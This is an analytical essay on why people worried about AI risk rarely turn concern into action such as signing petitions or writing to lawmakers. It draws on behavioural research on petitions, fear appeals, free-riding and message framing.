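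An advocacy team with these results loses nearly everyone before the click and has little to gain from a better form. A fundraising team loses about seven in eight clickers on the donation page, so it has good reason to examine that page too. The invented website's 10% click rate looks high and its 30% finishing rate looks poor next to the advocacy figures. The comparison is loose, because email click rates are based on all recipients, including those who never opened the message, and everyone on a mailing list has already shown some interest in the cause.

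The rates also vary considerably. TrueSense's *What the 2026 M+R Benchmarks Reveal About Nonprofit Fundraising* puts the click-through rate for advocacy emails at 2.3% and the response rate at 1.4%, which implies that only about 61% of those who clicked finished. The apparent decline may not be real. M+R warns against comparing editions because different non-profits take part each year and some calculations have changed. Each figure is also a separate median, so dividing one by the other gives only a rough rate.

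Campaigns on AI seldom publish figures for the steps between reaching people and getting them to act. ControlAI reports that in 2025 it worked on 14 videos with creators who had over 20 million subscribers between them, and that more than 30,000 people contacted lawmakers through its tools. The number who contacted lawmakers is about 0.15% of the number of subscribers, but this isn't a conversion rate. Many subscribers will not have watched the videos, some follow several of the creators, and some of the 30,000 must have found the tools another way.

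It also matters whether we count people or messages. Those 30,000 people sent over 160,000 messages, more than five each. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author put the campaign's mailing list at over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The 10,000 emails that won so few signatures came from that British group of about 50,000. A fifth of the group acted if each writer sent one email, but only 4% did if each sent five. Either way, at the rate those emails won signatures, the 1,200 emails in the worked example would win about one signature from a lawmaker.

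### An experiment with petitions on AI

One large study on AI did count people at several steps. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Each person was randomly assigned to read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician, or no speech. The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote automation and AI and to protect workers.

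People who read a speech had to answer questions about its content correctly before continuing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Next, the survey offered three Change.org petitions, one matching each speech, and people could choose one to sign or decline all three.

Almost 43% of the sample, about 4,900 people, said they would sign. Only 320 did, which is roughly 3% of the sample and about one in fifteen of those who said they would.

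In the group that read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition. The share fell by less than a third between opinion and intention, and by more than nine-tenths between intention and signature. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same signing rate across whole populations would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States, 3.3 million in Germany and 1.8 million in Italy. These estimates leave out the first step of the funnel, since no petition reaches everybody. They would hold only if every resident took a similar survey and was asked to sign at the end.

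The speeches changed what people wanted from politicians more than they changed their willingness to sign. The table shows the effect of each speech in percentage points, compared with reading no speech.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Said they would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not statistically significant) |

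Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces people's engagement, but this holds for only two of their three speeches, and mainly in the United States, where both lowered willingness to sign by about 5 points. In Germany and Italy the drops were too small to distinguish from chance. Most resources about AI risk are more like the third, pessimistic speech, which had no clear effect on willingness to sign. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of about 3 points, but people became noticeably keener on government action without becoming correspondingly keener to sign anything.

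People who read a speech also had to answer comprehension questions correctly, while the comparison group had nothing to read or answer. If this extra work made readers less willing to do anything further, it would account for some of the drop after the optimistic and balanced speeches, and it would also hide a real gain from the pessimistic one. Comparing the speeches with each other avoids this problem because all three required the same work. The pessimistic speech did about 4 points better than the other two.

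The effects on policy views weakened and may have disappeared. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no significant differences between the groups. A follow-up of that size would very probably have detected the original effects at full strength, but it could easily have missed them at half strength. Half of these respondents said they had become more politically active on AI and automation or soon would, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. The petition results give reason to doubt these answers.

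### Why so few of the willing signed

The survey's layout made signing harder than it needed to be. The question about signing was on page 15, but the link to the petition was on page 20, below the thank-you message. In between were questions about income, household, trust in institutions and use of technology. Battiston and colleagues had wanted to put the link next to the question, but the polling company didn't allow it. Paid respondents had finished by page 20, and many must have closed the window without noticing the link. To sign, the rest had to leave a survey in which they had been promised anonymity and put their names to a petition on another site.

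An experiment with a more convenient link gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) paid British adults to talk to an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and discussed something neutral with the control group. People who then said they wanted to sign could go straight to a separate website, where they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. The researchers counted only those who finished. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

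An increase of 19.7 points means that at least 19.7% of the treatment group signed, so a separate website and a request for personal details aren't enough on their own to limit signing to 3%. If a fifth of the people in the AI petition survey had signed, the fall from intention to signature would have been 23 points instead of 40. By that comparison, the late link and the awkward move to another site would explain a little over two-fifths of the 40-point fall, or about a quarter if the comparison uses the first study's 12.8 points.

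Both fractions could be too low, because the true signing rates include people who would have signed without persuasion and the increases don't. They could also be too high, because the British participants had just spent seven minutes with a persuasive machine and the petitions were for different causes. The procedure could well account for a large part of the fall, but the comparison can't show how large. It does rule out reading the 3% as the share of concerned people who would sign a petition if someone made it easy.

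The procedure can't be the whole explanation, though, because it was the same for all three petitions but the results differed. Of the people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one, although intentions had been much more evenly spread. If the whole sample's intentions were divided roughly like those of the group without a speech, even the balanced petition was signed by only about 9% of the people who intended to sign it, compared with 6% for the pessimistic petition and 3% for the optimistic one. Some intentions were evidently weaker than others, or people were less comfortable acting on them in public.

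The 43% was probably inflated from the start as well. Saying yes cost nothing, and the survey offered no way to say "perhaps".

However, Battiston and colleagues added about 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country, partly so that respondents wouldn't worry about standing out. They cite evidence that petitions do better when they already have signatures, so the fakes are more likely to have raised the signing rate than lowered it. The 320 signatures can't include the fakes, because the optimistic petition accounts for only about 38 of the 320 and had about 90 fakes across the three countries.

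Other limits affect what anyone can learn from the fall, though they don't help explain it. The study's registration, Battiston and colleagues' *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), included a plan to try to trace signatures back to the speeches by matching the times of signatures and questionnaires, but the team could not trace them. The table therefore shows effects on what people said they would do, and nobody knows whether any speech changed the number who signed. The speeches and petitions were also about jobs, so the results may not apply to extinction risk or to chatbots that harm teenagers. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

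Hackenburg and colleagues have evidence on completed signatures, and it fits the pattern in the AI survey. Of the eight strategies they compared, telling the model to concentrate on information about the issue had one of the largest effects on people's opinion of the petition but the smallest effect on signing. It still raised signing by 16 points. But someone who chose between two versions of a resource by asking readers whether they agreed with it could easily pick the one that produced fewer signatures.

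Battiston and colleagues recorded how many people clicked on the petition link in their AI survey but don't report the total, which is the most useful number missing from the study. If 3,000 of the 4,900 clicked and 320 signed, something about the petition site put people off. If only 400 clicked, nearly everyone had lost interest or closed the survey before reaching the site, and a better petition page would have added very few signatures.

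## Working out why concerned readers do nothing

Click counts show where readers stop, but not why. The same count can include a reader who doesn't know what the bill would do, one who thinks politicians ignore petitions, and one who meant to come back after dinner.

Health psychologists often sort such reasons with COM-B, a model that Susan Michie, Maartje van Stralen and Robert West published in 2011. In this model, a behaviour (B) happens only when someone has the capability (C), opportunity (O) and motivation (M) for it. According to *Ethical preparedness in health research and care*, the motivation must also be stronger than the motivation to do something else. A reader can be very worried about AI and still prefer to spend the evening with her children.

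Each of the three parts divides into two. The table applies them to a request to write to a legislator.

| Part | Question to put to the reader | Remedy if this is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological capability (knowledge and skills) | Whom would you write to, and what would you ask for? | Name the legislator, the bill and the date, and show a sample letter |
| Physical capability | Was anything on the page hard for you to read or use? | Fix the page, or offer a phone number |
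| Physical opportunity (time, tools, access) | What did you need at that moment that you didn't have? | Ask for less, or let people save the form and finish later |
| Social opportunity (other people's habits and views) | Whom do you know who has done this, and what would your friends think? | Let people act in a group, and show someone like them doing it |
| Reflective motivation (beliefs and plans) | What would happen if you wrote, and if you didn't? | Show what similar letters achieved, choose a better act, or accept the refusal |
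| Automatic motivation (emotions and habits) | How did you feel when you reached the request, and what did you do next? | Cut alarming material that leads nowhere, and send a reminder |

Researchers don't always agree on which category a cause belongs in. *Applying the Behavioural Change Wheel to Encourage Higher Welfare Food Choices* puts a shortage of money under physical capability, while *A systematic review of influences on engagement with remote health interventions* puts it under opportunity. This hardly matters, because the remedy either way is to ask for less money. But the second review also lists people's beliefs about what they can do under motivation, and it is useful to separate those beliefs from actual ability. A reader who can't write a clear letter needs a template, but one who can write it and doubts herself needs encouragement. Giving her a template may only confirm her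 doubts.

The best people to question are readers who reached the request and did nothing, and the best time is within a day or two, while they still remember. Fifteen or twenty short conversations will usually reveal the common obstacles, though not how common each one is. Starting with "What happened after you read the request?" works better than offering a list of reasons, because people will pick a respectable one from the list. The maker should also question some readers who did act. If both groups say they were busy, being busy doesn't explain why only one group acted.

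People can be sincerely wrong about why they act. When Nolan, Schultz and colleagues asked Californians why they saved energy at home (*Normative Social Influence Is Underdetected*, 2008), people rated their neighbours' behaviour as the least important reason. But their beliefs about what their neighbours did predicted their own energy saving better than the reasons they rated higher. An interview can therefore only suggest why readers do nothing. The maker of the material can test that explanation by changing one thing and counting completed acts again.

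The model comes with nine kinds of remedy. *Identifying barriers to the educational role of midwives in Cyprus* lists them as education, persuasion, incentives, coercion, training, enablement, modelling, restrictions and changes to people's surroundings. An article or video mostly supplies education and persuasion. Campaigners can't coerce anyone, but they can use the other six kinds, which they tend to overlook because they think of their product as something to read or watch.

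### Why one person's act can seem not worth its cost

Some readers who have the knowledge, time and concern to act still have a sensible reason to do nothing. The economist Mancur Olson described it in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A law that makes everyone safer protects the people who stayed at home as much as the people who campaigned for it. Each person does best by letting others do the work, which economists call free-riding, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody campaigns.

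A calculation with invented figures shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a proposed state law would cut each resident's chance of being killed by AI by one in a thousand. A reader who values her life at $10 million, which is near the figures American regulators use, should value the law at $10,000. Writing a letter costs her an evening, say $40. If the chance that her letter decides the vote is one in 100,000, then the letter's expected benefit to her is

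$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \$10{,}000 = \$0.10$$

The letter would cost her $40 and give her ten cents' worth of safety. Frightening her more wouldn't help much, because even if she thought the danger ten times greater, the letter would be worth only a dollar to her. To be worth $40, it would need a one in 250 chance of deciding the vote.

The result reverses if she counts the benefit to other people. In a state with a million residents, the same letter is worth a million times ten cents, or $100,000, far more than the $40 it costs. Someone who feels a duty to others can therefore write without miscalculating, and so can someone who thinks it wrong to enjoy a benefit that others worked for.

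Political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook dealt with the same puzzle about voting in 1968 by adding a term for what people get from the act itself. With *p* for the chance of deciding the outcome, *B* for the personal benefit, *c* for the cost and *d* for the new term, a person acts when

$$pB + d > c$$

The term *d* includes duty, identity ("people like me speak up about this") and the enjoyment of doing something with friends. Olson had made a similar point about organisations, which often attract members with benefits that outsiders can't get. The weakness of this answer is that *d* can explain anything, because we can always say that a person who acted had enough of it. The term is therefore useful only if someone can measure or change it.

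There is good evidence that some people do free-ride. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), asked Hong Kong students how many of their fellow students would join a democracy march, then told some of them how many were planning to. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that it would be lower became more likely to. Telling readers that thousands of people have already written may therefore make some of them less likely to write. Petitions seem to work the other way. They do better when they already have some signatures, perhaps because signing takes so little effort that people worry more about looking foolish.

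Diffusion of responsibility looks similar but requires no calculation. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Many students were visibly upset and weren't trying to save themselves trouble, but the duty to act didn't fall clearly on any one of them. An emergency in the next room is very different from a bill in committee, so the comparison with AI is only suggestive. If it holds, telling readers "nobody in your district has contacted this committee member yet" should work better than telling them "everyone must act", provided the first statement is true.

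### Fear without a workable response

Weak efficacy beliefs are another likely cause. Efficacy beliefs are beliefs that one can do the act (self-efficacy), that the act works (response efficacy), or that the group can succeed (collective efficacy). Kim Witte's 1992 extended parallel process model explains how they interact with fear. A person who meets a frightening message first judges how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to her. If it seems minor or remote, she stops paying attention. If it seems serious, she gets frightened and then judges whether the response works and whether she can carry it out.

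Her next step depends on that second judgement. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes the model, someone who sees a workable response tries to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Someone who doesn't see one tries to control the fear, by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or deciding that the threat is exaggerated. On this account, forty minutes on human extinction followed by a vague appeal to "get involved" is close to the worst case. A reader who dismisses it all as science fiction may have been more frightened than one who signed up for a newsletter.

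The model is plausible, but its strongest prediction appears to be wrong. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. Frightening messages outperformed milder messages or none by an average of 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They worked better when they assured people that they could act or that acting would work, but they did not backfire without that assurance. The meta-analysis identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones.

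An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) was much more favourable to Witte's theory. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour, and it found that threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. This is a stricter test, but the conclusion rests on the few experiments that qualified. Tannenbaum and colleagues have far more data, but it suits the question less well because only 71 of their 248 samples measured how afraid people were, and many of the behaviours were self-reported.

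*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and there a flipchart with a fear appeal led to no more tetanus vaccinations than a flipchart without one.

For someone making a resource about AI, the safest reading is that fear is unlikely to do harm on average and is more useful when paired with a believable way to respond. Fear appeals worked better for acts that people do once than for acts they must repeat, which is encouraging for a resource that asks readers to send a letter. But nearly all this research concerns dangers that people can reduce for themselves, while a reader who writes to a legislator depends on thousands of strangers acting too.

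### Whether believing in action is enough

Action on climate change also depends on strangers, so experiments on it are closer to the AI case. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues randomly assigned 31,324 US residents to one of 17 short exercises or to none. The most consistently effective exercise described campaigns that had succeeded, told people that taking part would make them happier and closer to others, and had them write about such experiences. It raised a combined score for public advocacy, such as sharing a video or promising to attend a march, by 10 points out of 100, and a score for political advocacy by 6. In follow-up experiments, neither the evidence of success nor the promise of good feelings worked as well alone. This is some of the best evidence that the *d* in the free-rider formula is real and that a message can increase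 it.

An exercise that paired threat and injustice with possible solutions, roughly Witte's approach, did less well. This is weak evidence against the approach, because the two exercises differed in more than emotion. One gave examples of victories, while the other had people write about whether climate action would make the world fairer.

Much of the score consisted of promises, but one outcome was a real letter to a representative, which the researchers delivered. Among people who did no exercise, 41% wrote one. That rate is very high, which suggests that paying people and posting their letters can do a lot to get letters written. A different exercise, which appealed to patriotism and the American way of life, raised letter-writing the most and would have brought the share to about 47%.

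Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, give a reason to doubt that efficacy beliefs are enough to make people act. They tested 17 exercises on 7,624 American adults. Teaching people how much various actions reduce emissions made those actions seem more effective but did not make people intend to do them. The exercise that raised intentions most had people imagine themselves in a bad future that climate action could have prevented. It made them angrier and more afraid but did not make the actions seem more effective.

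The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Sinclair and colleagues asked how much an action would help if many people did it. A free-rider can answer "a great deal" and still do nothing, because she doubts that her own contribution matters or that others will join in. Examples of campaigns that won address those doubts, unlike figures on tonnes of carbon. The maker of a page about AI risk should therefore give the reader grounds for thinking that a few letters like hers could affect the vote in question, as well as arguing that regulation would work. If no such grounds exist, the maker should look for a different action to suggest.

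### Large numbers and divided experts

Two further causes are often mentioned in discussions of AI risk, but the evidence for them is weaker. One is numbness to large numbers. Paul Slovic and other psychologists argue that feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so eight billion deaths may move people hardly more than eight thousand. In a well-known experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people gave more than twice as much after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and found no such difference, so it would be unwise to redesign a resource around this effect.

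The other is visible disagreement among experts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues the arguments speakers make in the AI debate. Six of them argue that complacency and denial are delaying safety work, two that fiction and culture have conditioned people to fear AI, and one that talk of extinction comes from men worried about losing status. A reader who hears this could decide to wait until the experts settle it. In a 2020 review of experiments on how people react to scientific uncertainty, Gustafson and Rice found that disagreement between scientists tended to have negative effects, such as lower trust, while error margins and ranges mostly did not.

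None of those findings shows that disagreement stops people from acting on AI. Large majorities want safety standards even though experts disagree publicly, probably because people can think companies should test their products without deciding how likely extinction is. When interviews suggest that disagreement is the obstacle, it is better to ask readers for something both camps could accept than to claim that experts agree, because any reader can disprove that claim with a search.

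### Death, exponential growth and personal reference

Trippenbach and colleagues offer the most specific account of why warnings about AI have failed to mobilise people. They name three barriers: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They infer these barriers from psychological research on other subjects, and nobody appears to have tested any of them directly on messages about AI. Their own experiment compared themes, and extinction came last. That result fits all three barriers, but it would also fit an audience that thinks extinction is unlikely.

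The argument about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing view of the world. The theory is now in doubt. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein, Cook and colleagues had many laboratories repeat a classic experiment in which Americans who had just written about their own death more strongly preferred an essay praising the United States to one criticising it. The effect did not appear, even in laboratories the original researchers had advised. Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had used smaller samples than planned and that a stricter analysis does find the effect. But Sætrevik and Sjåstad, in Norway, also failed to find it.

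Persuasion research doesn't support the theory either. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of its predictions about messages that mention death, which appeared in 89 of the samples they pooled. One prediction was that these messages would work better after a delay, once people had stopped pushing the thought of death away. The data supported none of the three. People may well dislike reading about extinction, but the claim that much of the public is inherently unable to engage with it goes far beyond the evidence.

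Exponential growth bias is much better established. People asked to extend a series that keeps doubling guess far too low, even if they are educated. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why scenarios of runaway AI progress feel unrealistic. No one has proven that the bias leads to inaction on AI. During the pandemic, however, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans underestimated how fast coronavirus cases were growing, and that correcting the mistake increased their support for social distancing. Researchers could run the same experiment with AI, but they might find little effect, since most Americans already say that AI is developing too fast, and they can want it slowed down without picturing exponential growth.

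The argument about personal reference starts from the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. It goes further in claiming that they will also act on it, and Sinclair and colleagues provide some support for this. People who imagined themselves in a damaged climate had stronger intentions afterwards than people who imagined a fictional character there. However, writing about why climate news mattered to them personally made people more willing to share the news but no more willing to act. The truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job already relates the risk to himself, but he sees nothing he can do about it.

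One counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite as a success although its subject was mass death on an unimaginable scale. They reply that the danger wasn't abstract in 1983, because millions of people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That explanation fits Europe better than the United States, where the film was first shown and few civilians had seen a bombed city. The film was set in and around Kansas City, among farmers, students and hospital staff. Perhaps a story can supply the personal connection that experience hasn't. If so, the barrier comes more from how people have presented extinction than from the subject itself.

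### When alarm spreads but effort falls

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each person completed one of 11 short exercises or, as a comparison, read a passage of literature. One exercise aimed to arouse negative emotions with "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about diet and emissions on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task, screening up to eight pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

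| Outcome | Response to the negative-emotion messages |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No fall on average (another exercise did best, with a gain of 2.3 points out of 100) |
| Support for climate policies | No fall on average (the best exercise gained 2.6 points), but a fall among people whose belief was low to moderate |
| Willingness to share | Up 12.1%, the largest gain of any exercise, with gains even among sceptics |
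| Trees planted | Down |

Of the 11 exercises, the gloomy messages increased sharing the most, but they reduced tree planting. Vlasceanu and colleagues consider several reasons for the split. The simplest is that agreeing to share takes a second, while screening columns of numbers to plant trees takes real effort. Fatigue may also have mattered, since the exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, and people who have already spent several minutes on a survey have less patience for such a task. When the researchers adjusted for time, they found that five other exercises increased planting, but some of the negative effects remained.

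Another possibility is that the gloom made planting a few trees seem futile. This is close to Witte's account of a threat with no adequate response, but the study didn't measure whether people felt that way. Or people may have felt that they had done their part by agreeing to post something. Vlasceanu and colleagues think this unlikely, because people who were willing to share also planted more trees. But keen people tend to do more of both, so sharing could still have reduced their motivation to plant.

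The tree task was also better at detecting harm than benefit, because about half of the participants completed all eight pages and no exercise could raise their total. The sharing question recorded only what people said they would do. The finding about people with weaker beliefs is also less certain, because average belief was about 86 out of 100 and few participants scored near the bottom. Even so, the study gives strong reason not to judge an alarming video about AI by how widely it spreads.

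### What predicts collective action

All these experiments tested brief messages, mostly on people alone at a screen. Social psychologists have also studied what distinguishes people who protest, petition and organise from those who don't. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined 182 results and found that a sense of injustice, a belief that the group can succeed, and identification with the group predicted collective action about equally well, each with a correlation of roughly 0.35. Each predictor therefore accounts for about 12% of the differences between people, which is the correlation squared. That is respectable for psychology, but most of the differences remain unexplained.

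Feeling angry about an injustice predicted action better than just judging something unfair, and identifying with a movement predicted it better than belonging to a social category. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) updated the analysis with more than 120,000 people and added a fourth predictor, moral conviction, the belief that something is wrong whatever the circumstances.

Most of the underlying studies are correlational, and many measured intentions rather than actions. People who go to a march come home angrier, more hopeful and more attached to the others who went, so part of each correlation probably reflects the effect of action on belief. The earlier analysis also found effects in experiments, which suggests that the predictors are at least partly causes.

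The four don't include knowing how large a risk is, and a typical explanation of extinction risk does little for any of them. The danger is to everybody, so readers have no particular group to identify with. It may come about by accident, so it is hard to say who has wronged them. Few readers have ever seen people like themselves change what an AI company does. Opponents of a data center have all of this. They are neighbours, a company wants to build something near their homes that most residents don't want, and a local board that meets in public can often refuse permission.

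## Choosing which risks to lead with

Most people who oppose a data center object to the effects it would have on their water, electricity bills and neighbourhood. Campaigners who worry mainly about extinction have noticed that many of these opponents take action. Some of these campaigners have concluded that a resource about AI risk should open with these local harms, while others think that would hide the main point.

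Framing is the choice of which aspect of a problem to put first. A resource can cover every risk, but it has to begin with one. Many readers see only the headline and first paragraph, so the opening largely determines who keeps reading and what they expect to be asked to do.

### The case for each opening

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for opening with near-term harms, although they accept that AI could cause extinction. Besides the psychological barriers they see in talk of extinction, they cite the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Most people can picture a teenager who killed himself after confiding in a chatbot, but they know machine takeovers only from films. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people with less money and less trust in institutions already see AI as part of a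 system that works against them. A message about jobs or children relates to that grievance without requiring anyone to accept a forecast.

They also argue that if everyday harms push AI up the public's list of priorities, politicians will feel pressure to regulate it, and some of the resulting rules will reduce the catastrophic risks too. They call this pressure "policy demand".

One argument for opening with extinction is that only the risk of catastrophe supports what the campaign wants, an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A reader who fears layoffs has good reason to want retraining or income support, but no particular reason to want a halt. Another argument is that unions, parents' groups and environmentalists are already working on present harms. In addition, ControlAI's briefings, which led with extinction, won over more lawmakers than anyone had predicted.

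*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a different reason to be direct. It advises people to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly what worries them, because people learn which views are reasonable from those they trust. On this view, campaigners who avoid mentioning extinction help to keep the idea sounding eccentric.

### A test of which messages Americans found compelling

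The main evidence for leading with jobs and children is a test that Seismic and Blue State, a campaign agency, ran with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The test used 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling.

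Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It stops people from rating everything highly, because they have to reject something each time. The simplest way to score a message is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Scores could range from −1, if everyone always chose a message as the least compelling, to 1, if everyone always chose it as the most compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the gap between the top and bottom themes is unlikely to be due to chance.

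The test's weakness is that nobody in it signed a petition or contacted a representative, although Trippenbach and colleagues say they wanted to find the messages most likely to make people do so. A forced ranking also puts one message last, however good they all are. If one message would get 12% of readers to write a letter and another 11%, the second could finish last even though it was nearly as useful.

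Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which was about zero without it. Poor wording could have hurt the existential risk theme too, but it would have to explain weak results in nearly every part of the population. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last of the six themes for most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

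Responses to other themes varied more by audience. People over 65 responded most strongly to the themes of children and jobs, and those aged 25 to 34 to inequality. Trump voters were among the few groups to respond well to the theme of weapons of mass destruction. Evidence from climate messages suggests that writing a different opening for each group may not help much. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten strategies on 13,544 Americans and found that their persuasiveness varied little across party lines.

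### A trial of what makes people willing to act

Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action. In a proposal on Manifund, it planned to show different groups different harms from AI and record both their intentions and real acts, such as signing a petition. The preregistered trial followed in March 2026, with 3,467 British participants and 11 arguments on subjects including environmental damage, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction.

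The Lab summarised the result in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. Environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job loss, the harm people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower, and extinction came last. AI safety advocates also give second-hand scores from the trial's index: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction.

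These scores circulate without the formula behind them, which makes the 14 easy to misread. It almost certainly doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, since then 100 would mean that everybody would. One common way to build such an index is to give the strongest argument 100 and express the others as a share of its effect:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{effect of this argument}}{\text{effect of the strongest argument}}$$

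If the Lab did this, and environmental harm raised willingness by 20 percentage points, extinction raised it by 2.8 points. A campaigner would have good reason to care about that difference. But if environmental harm raised willingness by only 2 points, extinction raised it by about 0.3, and the choice of argument hardly mattered. The index would be 14 in both cases. (Another common method stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes 0. The Lab can't have done that with a single measure, because extinction came last and still scored 14.)

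By the end of the trial, over a quarter of the participants had reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation. That impressive rate suggests that some of the willingness was genuine, but it doesn't show which argument produced the signatures, because it combines everyone in the trial. The most useful comparison would be between the share who signed after reading about extinction and the share who signed after reading about the environment. If those shares were close, the index would be a poor guide to what people do.

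Even with that breakdown, the trial could rank the arguments only roughly. If participants were divided evenly, about 315 people read each argument. A difference of less than about 7 percentage points in signing rates between two groups of that size could easily be due to chance, so the order of neighbouring arguments in the middle of the ranking means very little.

The Lab reportedly identified three factors that move people from concern to action: anger, the sense that the harm is arriving now, and concern for others, especially people one feels responsible for. Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety, which fits older research on protest. But the Lab randomly assigned arguments, not emotions, so people already inclined to act may simply have become angrier when they read about a company doing harm.

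Anger can also lead people to support policies the writer didn't intend to promote. *Emotions and Policy Views*, a draft paper by Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025), found that content that provokes anger gets much more engagement on social media. In its experiments with American participants, videos that aroused negative emotions increased support for protectionism and restrictive immigration policy. A resource that makes readers furious with AI companies may well get them to act, but perhaps in support of trade barriers instead of safety testing.

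### Why the two studies disagree about jobs

Jobs did best in the American test and only moderately in the British one. This is partly because the American test left out the environment, the strongest theme in the British trial. That can't be the only reason, since the Lab describes jobs as ranking much lower in Britain, not as a close second. The studies also took place five months apart in countries with different labour markets, and Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs made jobs especially pressing for Americans.

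The most interesting difference is that the Americans said which message was most compelling, while the British trial measured willingness to act. In Seismic's focus groups, people rarely connected losing a job to politics, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks that way can find the jobs message the most compelling and still have no reason to sign anything. A proposed data center gives people an obvious way to act, because a named official has to grant or refuse permission.

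This is only an interpretation, but it would be easy to test directly. Researchers could give everyone the same message about jobs and tell half of them about a specific bill that would protect workers. If that half were much more willing to act, the problem with the jobs message would be its lack of a remedy, and communicators could add one while still leading with jobs.

Messages about harm to children did well in the American test, and their scores varied little, but the British trial apparently had no argument devoted to the topic. The low score for damage to relationships is a poor guide to how such an argument would do, because a lonely adult who prefers a chatbot to his friends doesn't arouse the same feelings as a thirteen-year-old in danger.

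### Willingness and action

In the AI petition survey, only about one in fifteen of the people who said they would sign did so. That fraction may well differ between messages, so the message that makes the most people willing to act may not produce the most action. Suppose, using invented figures, that one opening makes 40% of readers willing and 2% of those act, while another makes only 15% willing and 10% of those act. The first produces 8 acts per thousand readers and the second produces 15. Extinction could plausibly work like the second opening, since it leaves most people unmoved but has persuaded a few to change careers, and neither study would detect this pattern.

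People are also bad at predicting what will move them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, whose Facebook advertisements for local events reached over 350,000 people in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The advertisements made either a polite request or an urgent demand. People said the polite ones would move them, but the urgent ones worked better. In the megastudy of climate messages, six of the ten strategies shifted attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations.

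Advocates of near-harm messages sometimes try to settle the matter by comparing participation in campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns for a global pause on the most powerful AI systems, reportedly drew about 300 people to a march in London in February 2026, said to be its largest protest. In Seattle, according to Truthout, residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium on data centers.

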